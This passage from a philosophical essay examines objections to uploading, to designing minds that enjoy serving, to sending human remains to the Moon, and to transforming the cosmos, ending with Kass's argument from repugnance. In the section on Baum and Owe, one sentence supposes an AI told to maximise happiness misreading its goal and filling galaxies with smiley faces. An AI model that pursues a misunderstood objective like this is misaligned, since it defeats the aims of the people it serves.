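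Ruth might instead say that the decision was not Daniel's to make. The 2023 paper suggests that some believers condemn suicide because it cheats God of the right to decide when a life ends, and that living for ever would do the same. If that is what Ruth meant, learning that Daniel survived gives her no reason to change her mind, though "suicide" was the wrong word. The judge can check by asking whether she would also object to a pill that let Daniel live for five hundred years in his own body. If she would, her complaint is that he is refusing to die when he should. Otherwise, she is objecting to what uploading does to his body.

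## Minds designed to enjoy serving

Daniel chose to upload, but someone designed to enjoy serving others made no such choice, because his makers decided what he would want before he existed. Suppose nobody in the group in the distant region wants to do laundry, so the group makes a man called Otto who loves doing it. He is as intelligent as his makers and can feel as much as they can. Clean sheets please him, and he looks forward to each day's work. Nobody beats him or locks him in, and nobody took him from a family.

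Philosophers who discuss such beings usually have robots in mind, but most of their arguments apply to Otto whether he is mechanical or biological. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, gives the strictest description. His willing servants are about as clever as people, enjoy their service, do nothing immoral in the course of it and could stop at any time. They have wanted to serve from the start, so nobody brainwashed them. Everything they want is connected with their service. Otto meets all these conditions, and much of the dispute is about the last one.

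### Petersen's defence

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, accepts that enslaving a person is wrong whatever the person is made of. But he thinks slavery involves making someone work against their will, and Otto works willingly. He also accepts that it is wrong to rewire an existing person to want to serve, so he defends only creating people who want to serve from the beginning.

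Petersen starts with retrievers, which breeders shaped to love fetching. Nobody thinks it cruel to let a retriever fetch. He argues that if breeders could make one as intelligent as a person without changing its love of fetching, it still wouldn't be obviously wrong to throw it a stick. Most humans would find such a life unfulfilling because they don't care about fetching for its own sake. Petersen relies on a view of intelligence as skill at adapting in pursuit of goals, whatever those goals are.

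In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes any kind of person at the press of a button. He asks which buttons it would be permissible to press, and moves by small steps from ordinary reproduction to Otto.

1. The machine combines a couple's DNA and grows the baby in an artificial womb. The baby is just like one they might have had anyway, and the method is not much stranger than IVF with a surrogate mother.
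2. It makes a person with a similar mind out of metal and plastic. If the minds are alike, the material shouldn't matter.
3. It makes someone who dislikes tobacco, or who takes unusual pleasure in sculpture or mathematics. Parents work hard to instil such tastes, and other people generally approve.
4. It makes someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy.
5. It makes someone whose greatest pleasure is looking after two particular children, or doing laundry.

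For the second step, Petersen supposes that natural selection one day gives humans the same tastes. A mother would do nothing wrong by having such a child. The machine could make a molecular duplicate of the child, who would be exactly as free as the original, so he sees no reason why making the duplicate would be wrong.

This is a good argument about the duplicate but a weaker one about its makers. If two identical babies were born, one to a couple who wanted a child and the other to a couple who wanted something to sell, the second couple would have behaved worse. Petersen therefore can't infer from identical results that both ways of producing them are equally innocent.

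### Whether Otto is worse off

One objection is that Otto's life is a poor one, however much he enjoys it. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because some pleasures are higher than others. Petersen replies that, for Mill, the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have tried both, and Otto might well try Shakespeare and still prefer doing laundry. An objective list theorist would still object that Otto has no friends.

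But even if a sculptor's life is better than a launderer's, Petersen asks who has been wronged. As with the happiness machine, Otto would not otherwise exist, since someone with a sculptor's basic desires would have been someone else. One might object that the same robot body could run either program, so the robot loses out when it gets the laundry program. Petersen replies that the robot would then have to exist before anyone programmed it, so taking apart an unprogrammed body would harm somebody, which he thinks is absurd.

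He grants that if the group can make only one person, it should make the sculptor, because an act can be wrong for producing less well-being even if it harms nobody in particular. But if it can make both, making Otto simply adds a life worth living. Anyone who thinks it wrong to add a worthwhile life because better ones are possible should also want to stop animals from breeding, and humans too if the machine could make beings with finer pleasures than ours.

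Petersen acknowledges in his 2007 paper that the permissibility of adding such lives is the most controversial premise in Derek Parfit's argument for the "repugnant conclusion". According to that conclusion, some vast population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. A critic who rejects the premise would have to say what is wrong with adding a contented life that harms no one.

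Other welfare objections concern what happens to a servant later on. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, describe Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. They point out that servants have tended to die early, and that if a bomb shelter has room for only one more, the owner will get the place. If the owner dies first, Robo-Jeeves will have to reorganise everything he cares about. These are predictions, and whoever makes such servants could reduce these harms. Petersen says, for example, that if people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe a robot that loves doing laundry some unnecessarily dirty clothes to wash.

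Finally, people who grow used to Otto might start expecting the same cheerfulness from human cleaners. Petersen replies that most of us manage to remember that tastes differ, for example that not everybody likes haggis, and that education would help. He may be too optimistic, because employers benefit from believing that their cleaners enjoy the work. He makes a similar point in the earlier paper, warning that people would have strong incentives to find robot servitude acceptable and that intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for slavery.

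### Autonomy

Bales doesn't claim that Otto would have been better off never existing. He argues that the makers of a willing servant impair its autonomy, meaning its capacity to govern itself. (*The Philosophical Quarterly* published a version of his paper in 2025.) His argument has two assumptions, which he supports with examples but does not try to prove:

- Autonomy depends partly on how a person stands in relation to others. A slave lacks it partly because of the slaveholder.
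- Autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her desires. In a story by Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, until a dean hypnotises Beth into a psychological twin of Ann. The two are now much alike, but it is natural to think that only Ann is governing herself.

Bales then finds two faults in willing servitude. One is that all the servant's wishes depend on what humans want. It wants to vacuum because some human wants a clean room, and to cook because some human wants to eat. He compares the servant with the deferential wife in a 1973 paper on servility by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. Unlike the servant, even a wife like this would have some wishes of her own.

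The other fault is the reason the servant has these wants. Parents, friends and the laws of physics shape everybody without stopping people from governing themselves. In Bales's view, an outside influence on someone's desires impairs her autonomy when it shows a lack of respect for her as an agent. Designing a mind to want to serve you because that suits you treats it as a tool. He concludes that there are strong reasons against making willing servants, but he does not claim that they are decisive.

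Petersen answers an earlier version of this complaint. Immanuel Kant held that nobody should use a person *merely* as a means, and Otto's employers don't, because clean laundry is Otto's own goal as well as theirs. Otto can also reflect on his desires and reject them, just as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating. But Gandhi had a reason to go hungry because he cared about other things, while Otto wants only to wash, so it is hard to see what would lead him to give it up. Mele holds that makers compel a being to have a desire when they implant one it is practically unable to shed.

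Bales answers the point that the servant would not otherwise exist by arguing that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as when the landlord read his tenant's diary. Bales's own example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat more healthily. Gregory Kavka described a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, and Bales agrees with him that this is wrong even if the child is glad to be alive. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) goes further, arguing that creators probably have extra duties to the beings they create.

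These examples refute the general defence that nobody can complain about an act that brought him into being, but they don't show that Otto has a complaint. Unlike the enslaved child, who will have to obey people against its will, Otto obeys willingly. His makers also did not override any choice of his, whereas the wife had already chosen her dinner.

Bales's argument also weakens as Otto becomes less like a pure servant. Bales accepts that, on Mele's theory, makers could ensure that a being serves them to some extent without impairing its autonomy, provided they gave it other desires and the ability to lose some of them. His objection about borrowed wishes applies to a being that wants to please people, but Otto loves the washing itself. Bales therefore has to rely mainly on the makers' reasons for giving Otto that love.

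His objection is about rights and is made on the servant's behalf. It is also a welfare objection for anyone who, like Bales, counts autonomy among the things that make a life go well.

### Self-respect

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a large talking animal wants diners to eat it. It comes to the table, recommends parts of its own body and goes off to shoot itself. Zaphod, one of the diners, thinks this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Another diner, the Earthman Arthur, asks for a green salad instead.

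Schwitzgebel and Garza side with Arthur. They argue that the animal is the diners' equal, yet it values its life below one of their meals. In their view, it fails in a duty to itself, though its makers are to blame. They propose that any artificial mind deserving as much moral consideration as a human should have an appropriate sense of its own value.

*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) applies this to a gentler case, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an "Artificial Friend" devoted to a disabled girl called Josie, and would give her life to make Josie's even modestly better. She is content, and nobody is unhappy because of her. Schwitzgebel nevertheless calls her creation "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity".

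He does not object to humble work. He describes a man who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since the 1980s, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot who chose such a life for similar reasons would not lack self-respect. It would leave if the job turned bad, and it wouldn't hand over its motorcycle just because somebody wanted it, whereas Klara would hand over anything.

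Schwitzgebel argues that self-respect is good in itself. Everyone should recognise the worth of other people, and it would be odd to make an exception for oneself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and respected them all, it would be strange to stop respecting one of them on realising that it was you. He also thinks that changing Adams's animal so that it appreciates its own value, while altering as little else as possible, would improve the universe, even setting aside any later effects. He admits that this will persuade only people who share the intuition, and that a classical utilitarian probably won't.

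The mirror example does show that Klara is mistaken about herself. It is harder to show that her mistake is bad enough to make creating her wrong, when she is happy and useful. Schwitzgebel supports that claim with other cases, including parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it nine happy years and then painlessly kill it. But like Kavka's couple, these parents do something to their child that nobody does to Klara.

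The objection applies to Otto only if he undervalues himself. Someone can love doing laundry, know he is anyone's equal and refuse to wash for a customer who insults him. But Otto's makers have designed him badly if he would risk his life to save laundry from a fire.

Schwitzgebel also asks readers to picture a society of such servants, which he compares to a master race living among slaves who think nothing of themselves. This objection is mostly about equality, and it would not apply if everyone, humans included, were equally eager to serve everyone else.

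### The makers' vices

According to Schwitzgebel's summary, Bartek Chomanski argued in 2019 that making servile beings exhibits the vice of manipulativeness. This complaint is about the makers, so it doesn't require Otto to be worse off. But manipulators usually bypass someone's judgement, and Otto had no judgement to bypass before he existed.

Petersen had already replied to a similar complaint in 2007. He thought it didn't help to call designing willing servants vicious, since we would still want to know why it is vicious. But sometimes we can say why, as in the case of a couple who order a child designed to find their jokes hilarious. The child enjoys laughing and is no worse off, but the couple still look contemptible because they were prepared to make a person to get an admiring audience.

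The group that wanted its washing done may have had much the same attitude. Bales would call it disrespect towards Otto, which makes the complaint a rights objection. A critic who says only that the makers have debased *themselves* is making a purity objection, and she could still make it if Otto, fully informed, told her he had no complaint against anyone.

### Owning a contented servant

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that owning such a being may be wrong in itself, which is a separate objection. They imagine a future in which people own digital minds and do what they like with them, as they do with software today.

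Petersen is strongly inclined to think that nobody can own a person of any kind, and he says that a servant who wants to leave is free to go. On this view, people who pay for a servant's creation do not own it, just as a couple who pay an obstetrician do not own their child. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson defends owning robots, but only because she thinks they need not be persons. She adds that it would be wrong to build robots to whom we owe personhood.

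Ownership could make a difference to Otto even though he never wants to leave. An owner could sell him, lend him out or switch him off, so his good life would depend on the owner's good nature. Part of the objection is about risk, which laws against cruelty might reduce. The rest is about rights, because even a slaveholder who is always kind claims a power over another person that nobody should have.

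The group can remedy this simply by setting Otto free. That would satisfy critics who object to ownership, and any who still object if he stays and keeps washing are objecting to his design. Freeing him doesn't require giving him every other right at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that digital beings with votes could multiply until they controlled most of society, which some people would regard as a disaster. This is a reason to be careful about giving digital beings the vote, but it doesn't justify keeping anyone as property.

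### A music lover, a novice and a willing dinner

Three comparisons help to show what each objection is about. The first is a being whose makers give it a consuming love of music, the second is a girl whose parents raise her from infancy to be a nun, and the third is Douglas Adams's animal, which was bred to want to be eaten.

On Mele's account, if the music lover can't lose its passion and has no other interests, its makers have compelled it just as Otto's makers compelled him. Bales notices this consequence, which means that the account does not object to servitude in particular. On Bales's own account, the makers' reasons matter. They respected the being if they wanted it to enjoy music, but impaired its autonomy if they wanted a pianist for their dinner parties, even if it plays the same pieces with the same joy in both cases. A critic who doesn't think this difference matters should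 also drop Bales's argument against creating Otto.

The novice nun's case resembles Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of two space probes. Sun Probe wakes in orbit already longing to dive into the Sun for science, and dies in ecstasy three days later. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, slowly settles on a career in solar science, and makes the same dive for the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more freely because it had time to consider other lives. They therefore want makers to give any mind that can reflect on its values a real opportunity to explore and change them.

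A girl who meets other kinds of people and may leave the convent at 18 is like Second Probe. If her parents hide every other life from her, she is closer to Sun Probe, and many people would object on her behalf. Otto's makers could also give him a childhood, but if they designed his tastes so that he was certain to return to the laundry, seeing other ways to live would not affect his choice. Schwitzgebel says that a person's eventual values should not be guaranteed in advance.

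| Objection | Kind | Otto | Music lover | Novice nun | Willing dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its life lacks important goods | Welfare | Yes, on an objective list theory | Yes, if it cares only for music | Only if convent life lacks them | Yes, since the animal dies for a meal |
| All its wishes come from other people's | Rights | Not clearly | No | No | Yes |
| Its makers gave it those wishes for their own convenience | Rights | Yes | Only if they wanted a performer | Only if her parents stood to gain | Yes |
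| It undervalues itself | Rights, perhaps purity | Only if he would die for the pillowcases | No | No | Yes |
| Its makers are manipulative | Rights or purity | Perhaps | Only if they wanted a performer | Only if they deceive her | Yes |
| Someone owns it | Rights | Only until the group frees him | Only if its makers keep it | No | Probably |

Because the animal attracts nearly every objection, it is a powerful example but a poor test of any single argument. Petersen himself thinks the case is probably impermissible "on various grounds", though he does not list them.

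### What "degrading" adds

Suppose the group accepts all this and makes a second launderer. He has friends and a garden, draws a wage, and tried other work during a long youth. His fondness for washing is one of many tastes, and he may lose it. He knows he is anyone's equal, and nobody owns him. But the group gave him that fondness because it needed a launderer, and the critic still finds this degrading.

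The critic may think laundry is beneath a person. The judge can ask her about Petersen's example of a scientist whose makers gave her a passion for curing cancer. Petersen points out that the scientist would also be a willing servant. If the critic admires the scientist, her objection is to the laundry, and she ought to consider what that implies about people who wash clothes for a living.

A critic may think it unnatural to design minds that enjoy serving. Petersen suggests that followers of Aristotle could hold that humans are meant to be a certain way and that it is wrong to make them otherwise. He adds that this objection can't apply to robots, which have no nature except the one their designers give them. If the critic objects to designing a flesh-and-blood launderer but not a metal one, she probably holds the human form sacred. Her objection is then to sacrilege, much like the theologians'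 complaint about uploading.

Or she may think that nobody should create a person for his usefulness, however well they treat him afterwards. But many farmers have wanted a son partly to help with the work. If she doesn't condemn them, it is probably because a farmer's son can turn out to hate farming, and the second launderer can likewise turn out to hate laundry. If she does condemn them, her view is consistent, but it may be Bales's complaint about disrespect rather than one about purity.

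The example of the animal can be improved in the same way. In the new version, it grows up free, lives to a great age and never values itself below anyone. After it dies naturally, its friends learn that it wanted them to eat it, and not out of deference. A guest who still finds the dinner vile has a purity objection, but "defiling" would be a better word for it than "degrading", since nobody at the table treated the animal as an inferior.

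The charge that such service is degrading therefore seems to depend mostly on inequality. It applies to Klara and Robo-Jeeves, who rank themselves below people no better than they are, but not to a servant who has equal standing with everyone else.

"Degrading" can also mean something that the objections from welfare and rights leave out. Suppose two launderers are equally happy, and other people treat both with perfect respect. One knows that he is everyone's equal. The other has never realised it, and nothing that ever happens to him would have gone better if he had. Schwitzgebel would say that something is still missing from the second man's world. A critic could agree, and call his condition degrading, without thinking that he is worse off or has a claim against anyone. She would regret it, but she could hardly think it bad enough to wish that he had never been made.

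## Sacred places and an untouched cosmos

Unlike wireheads, uploads and launderers, a moon has no life that can go well or badly, so nobody can make it worse off or violate its rights. People still object to what others do there, and in January 2024 one such objection led the White House to call a last-minute meeting.

### Ashes on the Moon

The Navajo, also known as the Diné, first objected to human remains being sent to the Moon in 1998. That January NASA launched Lunar Prospector, a probe carrying about an ounce of the ashes of Eugene Shoemaker, a planetary scientist who had always wanted to go to the Moon. Albert Hale, then president of the Navajo Nation, said that people could study the Moon and even walk on it, but that putting human remains there was sacrilege. Barentine, in *‘Unacceptable to our people’*, reports that NASA's scientists had not realised anyone would mind, and that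 its director of public affairs promised to consult Native Americans before doing anything similar. NASA crashed the probe into the Moon the following year, as planned.

By 2023 NASA was paying private companies to carry its instruments to the Moon. One of them, Astrobotic, sold the spare room on its Peregrine lander to other customers, including Celestis and Elysium Space, which sell memorial flights for cremated remains from about $13,000. By Barentine's count, Celestis booked places for 66 people. TRT World's *Largest Indigenous tribe opposes US plans to bury human remains on Moon* gives 69 "participants", including a dog.

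Navajo Nation President Buu Nygren wrote to NASA and the Department of Transportation on 21 December. He asked them to delay the launch and consult the tribe immediately, according to the Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren asks NASA to delay January moon launch* (2023). He called leaving human remains on the Moon "tantamount to desecration of this sacred space" and accused NASA of breaking its promise.

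NASA replied that it was only one customer among several. SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon* quotes Chris Culbert, a NASA programme manager, as saying the agency had no framework for telling companies "what they can and can't fly". The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, said the law let it consider only safety and national security. Nygren told Native News Online (2024) that the government had promised consultation only on NASA missions. He had answered that the promise should apply to any mission with NASA funding. NASA had awarded Astrobotic $108 million to develop the lander for this mission, according to Woodard (2024), in *Tribes Call on NASA to Halt Desecration of the Moon*.

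Astrobotic pointed out that the capsules would stay inside the lander and never touch the lunar surface. Charles Chafer, the chief executive of Celestis, said "Nobody owns the Moon" and described the flights as a reverent celebration. Celestis added that "no single culture or religion should exercise a veto on space missions".

Peregrine took off on 8 January and began leaking fuel within hours. Ten days later Astrobotic steered it back into the atmosphere, where it burned up over the South Pacific.

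A month after the launch, Nygren met NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson. The Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection* reports that NASA was willing to review its policies but would make no firm commitment before a legal review. Barentine wrote in 2025 that American law still did not restrict sending human remains to the Moon or require anyone to consult Native Americans first. Celestis still sells flights. Its next deep-space mission, planned for late 2026, will carry remains beyond the Earth and Moon, according to *Celestis books Stoke Space rocket for 2nd-ever deep space memorial flight*.

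### Sacrilege and a broken promise

Nygren's letter made at least two complaints: that ashes defile the Moon, and that NASA had broken its word. The second would have force even if nobody thought the Moon sacred, because people can complain when someone breaks a promise to them.

NASA had made no promise at the time of the 1998 dispute, yet Hale objected in much the same terms as Nygren did 25 years later. So the broken promise can't be the root of the objection, though it explains much of the anger at NASA in 2024 and why the letter asked for consultation. In the Navajo Nation's *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon*, Nygren said that "the moon is not a place for human remains", so he would still have objected if NASA had kept its promise to consult him and then approved the ashes.

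Barentine also objects to exclusion. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an agreement between states, so the Navajo Nation depends on the US government to speak for it, and its members are only 0.12% of the US population. Barentine concludes that consultation is not enough and that indigenous peoples should have to give free, prior and informed consent. That goes well beyond a fair hearing, because it would give a veto to each people whose consent was required.

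The companies answered only part of the complaint about defilement. Nygren wrote that people might regard such remains as discards anywhere else, and Barentine quotes Justin Ahasteen, who runs the Navajo Nation's Washington office, as saying that the Moon was becoming a graveyard and a waste site. Keeping the capsules inside the lander and handling them reverently may partly answer the charge of dumping waste. But Diné tradition has a strong aversion to the remains of the dead, and careful handling would still have left the capsules on the Moon. The remark that nobody owns the Moon did not address the objection, because Ahasteen said his people were asking for respect and claimed no sovereignty there.

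Chafer had a better argument when he said that if regulators considered every religion's beliefs, they would probably never approve a mission. The Space Review's *The intersection of cultural beliefs and mythos with non-governmental space activities* warns that Beijing could raise cultural objections to delay American missions, since Chinese tradition puts a goddess, Chang'e, on the Moon. It also points out that the Navajo Nation misread a federal guide cited in Nygren's letter. The guide mentions "celestial bodies" among sacred sites, but it means places on Earth from which people can view them. The mistake does not affect the promise NASA made in 1998, though. The fear of endless objections is a reason to deny religious groups a veto, but regulators can still meet with them. The Diné objected to one kind of cargo and said repeatedly that they supported space exploration.

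Some people object to lunar burials without believing that the Moon is holy. Burkett (2024), in *Ashes to Ashes, Moondust to Moondust*, treats the Moon as a commons, like an ocean, and borrows John Locke's rule that whoever uses a commons must leave enough, and as good, for others. Burkett admits that the Moon may have room to bury everyone now alive, but adds that later generations have a claim too. This objection is about fair shares, and it applies at least as strongly to the 96 bags of human waste that Apollo astronauts left behind.

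It is harder to say what the Diné would have lost. The Moon has a place in their ceremonies and songs, and Nygren said practitioners found it hard to think of anybody's ashes circling overhead every day. This distress is real, and possibly lasting for people who look up at the Moon when they pray. But as far as Nygren's statements show, nobody would have had to give up a ceremony. Harm to the community therefore seems a smaller part of this dispute than sacrilege, and the broken promise seems to account for much of the rest.

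### Sewage on a sacred mountain

The San Francisco Peaks, north of Flagstaff, Arizona, are also sacred to the Diné. In 1997, Barentine notes, medicine men warned people to stay away from the Peaks after learning that somebody had scattered cremated remains there. The defilement kept the Diné from using the Peaks, at least for a time.

A ski resort also operates on the Peaks, on federal land. In 2005 the US Forest Service, after consulting the tribes, approved a plan for the resort to make snow from treated sewage. The Navajo Nation, the Hopi and several other tribes sued. They said the water would contaminate the whole mountain, including the plants and soil they gather for healing and ceremonies. In *Navajo Nation v. United States Forest Service* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled against them eight to three. The majority reasoned that the resort covered about 1% of the mountain, that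 the tribes could still go everywhere they had gone before, and that the snow would not physically damage any plant, spring or shrine. It held that the only effect was on the worshippers' subjective spiritual experience. The dissenting judges replied that such experience is at the centre of religious practice.

The majority overlooked a kind of harm. A medicine man who thinks sewage has spoiled a plant will stop using it, and he and his patients lose a remedy they relied on, even if a chemist could find nothing wrong with the plant. He suffers this loss only because he believes the plant was defiled, so a judge can't assess the harm separately from the sacrilege. But she doesn't have to share his belief to see that he has lost something.

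Harm to a community therefore explains more of the dispute over the Peaks than of the one over the Moon, where nobody gathers anything. Broken promises explain less of the Peaks dispute, since the Forest Service did consult. Even clean water might not have satisfied everyone, because Navajo medicine men and the Hopi went to court around 1980 to stop the resort from expanding at all, long before anyone proposed using sewage.

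### The last man

Both disputes involve people who revere the place. Philosophers have also considered cases without such people, to test whether damaging nature would still be wrong. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth after the collapse of civilisation. The man spends his remaining time destroying every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly, with nobody left to miss them. Routley thought this would be permissible under traditional Western ethics, which condemned only harm to people. He thought it was plainly wrong, and concluded that we must value nature for more than its usefulness to humans.

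Routley's last man kills living things, so someone who cares about welfare can object on behalf of the animals whose lives he cuts short. To test the case for lifeless nature, suppose instead that everything else is dead and he uses his last hour to scatter the rings of Saturn. This still seems wrong to some people, but it is a much weaker example. If he needed the ice to drink, hardly anyone would blame him. The pointlessness of the destruction may be what offends us, rather than the loss of the rings.

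Two philosophers who wrote about altering other planets disagree on roughly this point. Holmes Rolston (1986) held that the value lies in the planets themselves. On his view, natural processes are the creative forces behind everything in the universe, including life, so what they make can be valuable even where nothing lives. One of his rules was to respect any natural place worthy of a proper name. Saturn's rings and the great volcano on Mars would qualify, but much unnamed rubble would not. His rule therefore supports protecting many places but not the whole cosmos.

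Robert Sparrow (1999) argued that terraforming, which means changing a planet until life from Earth can live there, would show two vices in the people who did it: insensitivity to beauty and hubris. This is close to a purity objection, since it condemns what the terraformers' conduct reveals about them. The objection also depends on who they are. A geologist who had long loved the Martian deserts, and who agreed to terraform them only to save refugees from a dying Earth, might have neither vice.

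### Keeping Earth and transforming the rest

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose leaving Earth and its surroundings as they are, for humans and the other life here, and turning everything else within reach into whatever has the most moral value. A planet might be rearranged into a single giant mind, for example. They present this as a bargain between people who want to preserve life on Earth and people who would replace it with something better, and they think each side would give up little. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, and only five probes have ever left for interstellar space. Nick Bostrom discussed a similar division in 2014, with almost everything turned into matter arranged for pleasure, and suggested that the preserved part could even be the whole galaxy.

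Baum and Owe also regard the division as insurance. An AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and fill the galaxies with smiley faces, but Earth would survive as long as the boundary held. The bargain might also prevent a war between the two sides.

It offers much less to someone who wants the cosmos itself left alone. She would keep one small region and lose the rest. Baum and Owe doubt her view. They say it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet would be good, and that it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. On Dworkin's account of the sacred, for instance, it can be wrong to destroy something even if there is no reason to make more of it.

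Still, the second claim is plausible by itself, and the number of stars within reach makes it hard to reject. If each of the 20 billion accessible galaxies has 100 billion stars, we could reach about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, settling only the Solar System would forgo nearly all of that value. A preservationist would have to think that untouched rock and gas are worth more than all those lives, or that value doesn't add up in this way.

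People who call a barren cosmos a waste and people who call a settled one a desecration are both objecting to something that harms no one in particular. Someone who makes the first complaint therefore can't dismiss the second by asking who is harmed.

As a compromise, Baum and Owe suggest "exopreserves", which would work like national parks for other planets. These might satisfy Rolston, since they could protect the most remarkable places with little sacrifice. But they would not satisfy someone who values the cosmos being untouched, because the first settlement outside the parks would end that.

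### Distance, scale and prior attachment

If the Moon is holy, moving it farther away would not make it less so. Distance matters mainly because it affects what a community stands to lose. The Diné see the Moon on most clear nights and use it in their ceremonies. The critic's people, who revere a moon in another galaxy, may never have seen it and would learn of its destruction only if somebody told them. They could still call its destruction sacrilege, but they would find it hard to show that they had lost a practice.

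A claim that a place is sacred is stronger when believers have long been attached to it. A long attachment shows that they didn't invent their reverence to block a rival, and it gives other people fair warning. The believers may also have built ceremonies, and whole ways of life, around the place. The Diné, for example, revered the Moon long before anyone could land on it, so their claim is more persuasive than that of a sect that declares a moon holy a week after miners arrive. But age does not prove that a place is holy, and followers of a new religion may be just as sincere.

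Governments already take attachments to lifeless places seriously when the attachments are their own. NASA's *Lunar Landing and Operations Policy Analysis* (2022) says the United States may wish to preserve old landing sites on the Moon for their historic or cultural value, and recommends keeping the guidelines for the Apollo and Surveyor sites. *Can we protect historic sites on the moon* (David, 2026) reports that crashing used spacecraft into the Moon is becoming an attractive way to dispose of them, which makes the question more pressing. Someone who thinks a footprint at an Apollo site deserves protection can't reject the Navajo objection just because the Moon is lifeless. She can, however, point out that the Apollo sites are tiny and that NASA advises restraint in naming new ones.

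The burden of such a claim depends not only on the size of the place but also on how much the claim forbids. The Diné asked others to keep human remains off the entire Moon, which would still leave people free to explore it. A demand that nobody enter one crater could be more burdensome if the crater held most of the accessible ice.

By the same reasoning, a group can hold an entire galaxy sacred, and if it only asks others not to bury their dead there, it asks for little. If it forbids every use, it asks for much more, because at least 100 billion stars would be closed to everyone else. That is still only one of the 20 billion accessible galaxies. But if calling a galaxy holy were enough to close it, the eight billion people now alive could close two-fifths of the accessible galaxies by claiming one each, and a single person could close every galaxy to everyone else by calling them all holy.

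## Deciding whether revulsion is evidence of wrongdoing

A person who calls a galaxy holy or a practice vile may be right or wrong, so a judge who has found that an objection concerns purity still has to ask how likely it is to be true. Often the critic's only evidence is that the practice revolts her and many other people.

### Kass's argument

Leon Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, relied on this kind of evidence when he called for a ban on human cloning. Kass, a physician and bioethicist, had published an earlier version of the essay in June 1997, a few months after scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

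1. The thought of cloning people repels almost everyone, believers and atheists alike. Even the scientist who cloned Dolly said he would find it offensive.
2. Revulsion is not an argument, and people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them.
3. In crucial cases, however, revulsion expresses a "deep wisdom" that people cannot fully put into words. Nobody can fully explain the horror of eating human flesh, or of incest between a father and his consenting daughter, and nobody thinks the horror suspect for that reason.
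4. Cloning is a crucial case, because people sense at once that it violates things they rightly hold dear.
5. Widespread revulsion is therefore evidence of a violation unless someone rebuts it, and the burden of proof falls on those who call it timidity or superstition.

Kass admits that people get over some revulsions, so he needs something other than the strength of the feeling to tell those from the crucial cases. He also argues that a cloned child would carry a genotype that has already lived, and that her parents would compare her with the original, which is a welfare objection. He adds that cloning would give makers a despotic power over the people they make, which resembles Bales's complaint about willing servants. If these arguments succeed, they condemn cloning whether or not it revolts anyone.

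Kass also holds that separating procreation from sex, love and intimacy is dehumanizing, "no matter how good the product". In vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be dehumanizing too by that standard. Tens of thousands of Americans were already using fertility clinics when he wrote, and few people now find IVF revolting.

### The parity argument

Kass argues that it is itself a moral position to require only that cloning avoid bodily harm and that everyone involved give informed consent. He calls this the liberal view, and says that people who hold it dismiss any other worry as "symbolic", by which they mean "unreal". The parity argument generalises his point. It holds that someone who counts only welfare and consent has already taken one side in the dispute, so they can't use that standard as a neutral test of the other side.

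Kronqvist and Elgabsi make a similar complaint about Haidt's story of Julie and Mark. In one version, Haidt asked whether two consenting adults "who happen to be siblings" may make love. This wording makes consent central and kinship incidental. They follow the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought almost all the concepts people use to describe their lives already involve evaluation.

Reactions to particular cases are also a normal starting point in ethics. A writer for Econlib (2009), discussing Kass, holds that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. Many philosophers reject hedonism because plugging into Nozick's experience machine seems to them a mistake, so they can hardly object when Kass says that cloning seems wrong to him.

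The parity argument shows that nobody can rule out purity objections by definition, but it does not show that they are as likely to be true as objections about suffering. Nearly everyone, including people who care about purity, agrees that suffering is bad, while people who care about purity disagree about what is impure. For example, some people ski on mountains that others hold sacred. But a welfarist also needs the claim that *nothing else* is bad, and the agreement about suffering does not extend to that claim.

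### When a feeling counts as evidence

Revulsion is evidence that a practice is wrong only if people are more likely to feel it towards wrong practices than towards innocent ones. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a practice is wrong on grounds of purity, which is odds of 1 to 9. If people are twice as likely to be revolted by practices that are wrong in this way as by innocent ones, their revulsion doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they are equally likely to be revolted by both, the chance stays at 10%.

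It is hard to find out which ratio is right. Some revulsion does seem to track real wrongs. Many people feel sick when they read about slave auctions, or about cannibals who kill their victims, and both are gravely wrong. But we can tell they are wrong from what happened to the victims, so these cases show only that revulsion sometimes accompanies wrongs we could recognise without it. The case of Jennifer, the laboratory assistant who ate flesh from a donated corpse, is a better test because nobody was killed, but for the same reason we have no independent way to check whether revulsion at what she did is correct.

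People also fail to feel revulsion at some wrongs. Many who lived alongside slavery were not revolted by slave auctions, but would have been disgusted to share a table with the people sold there.

### Disgust's record

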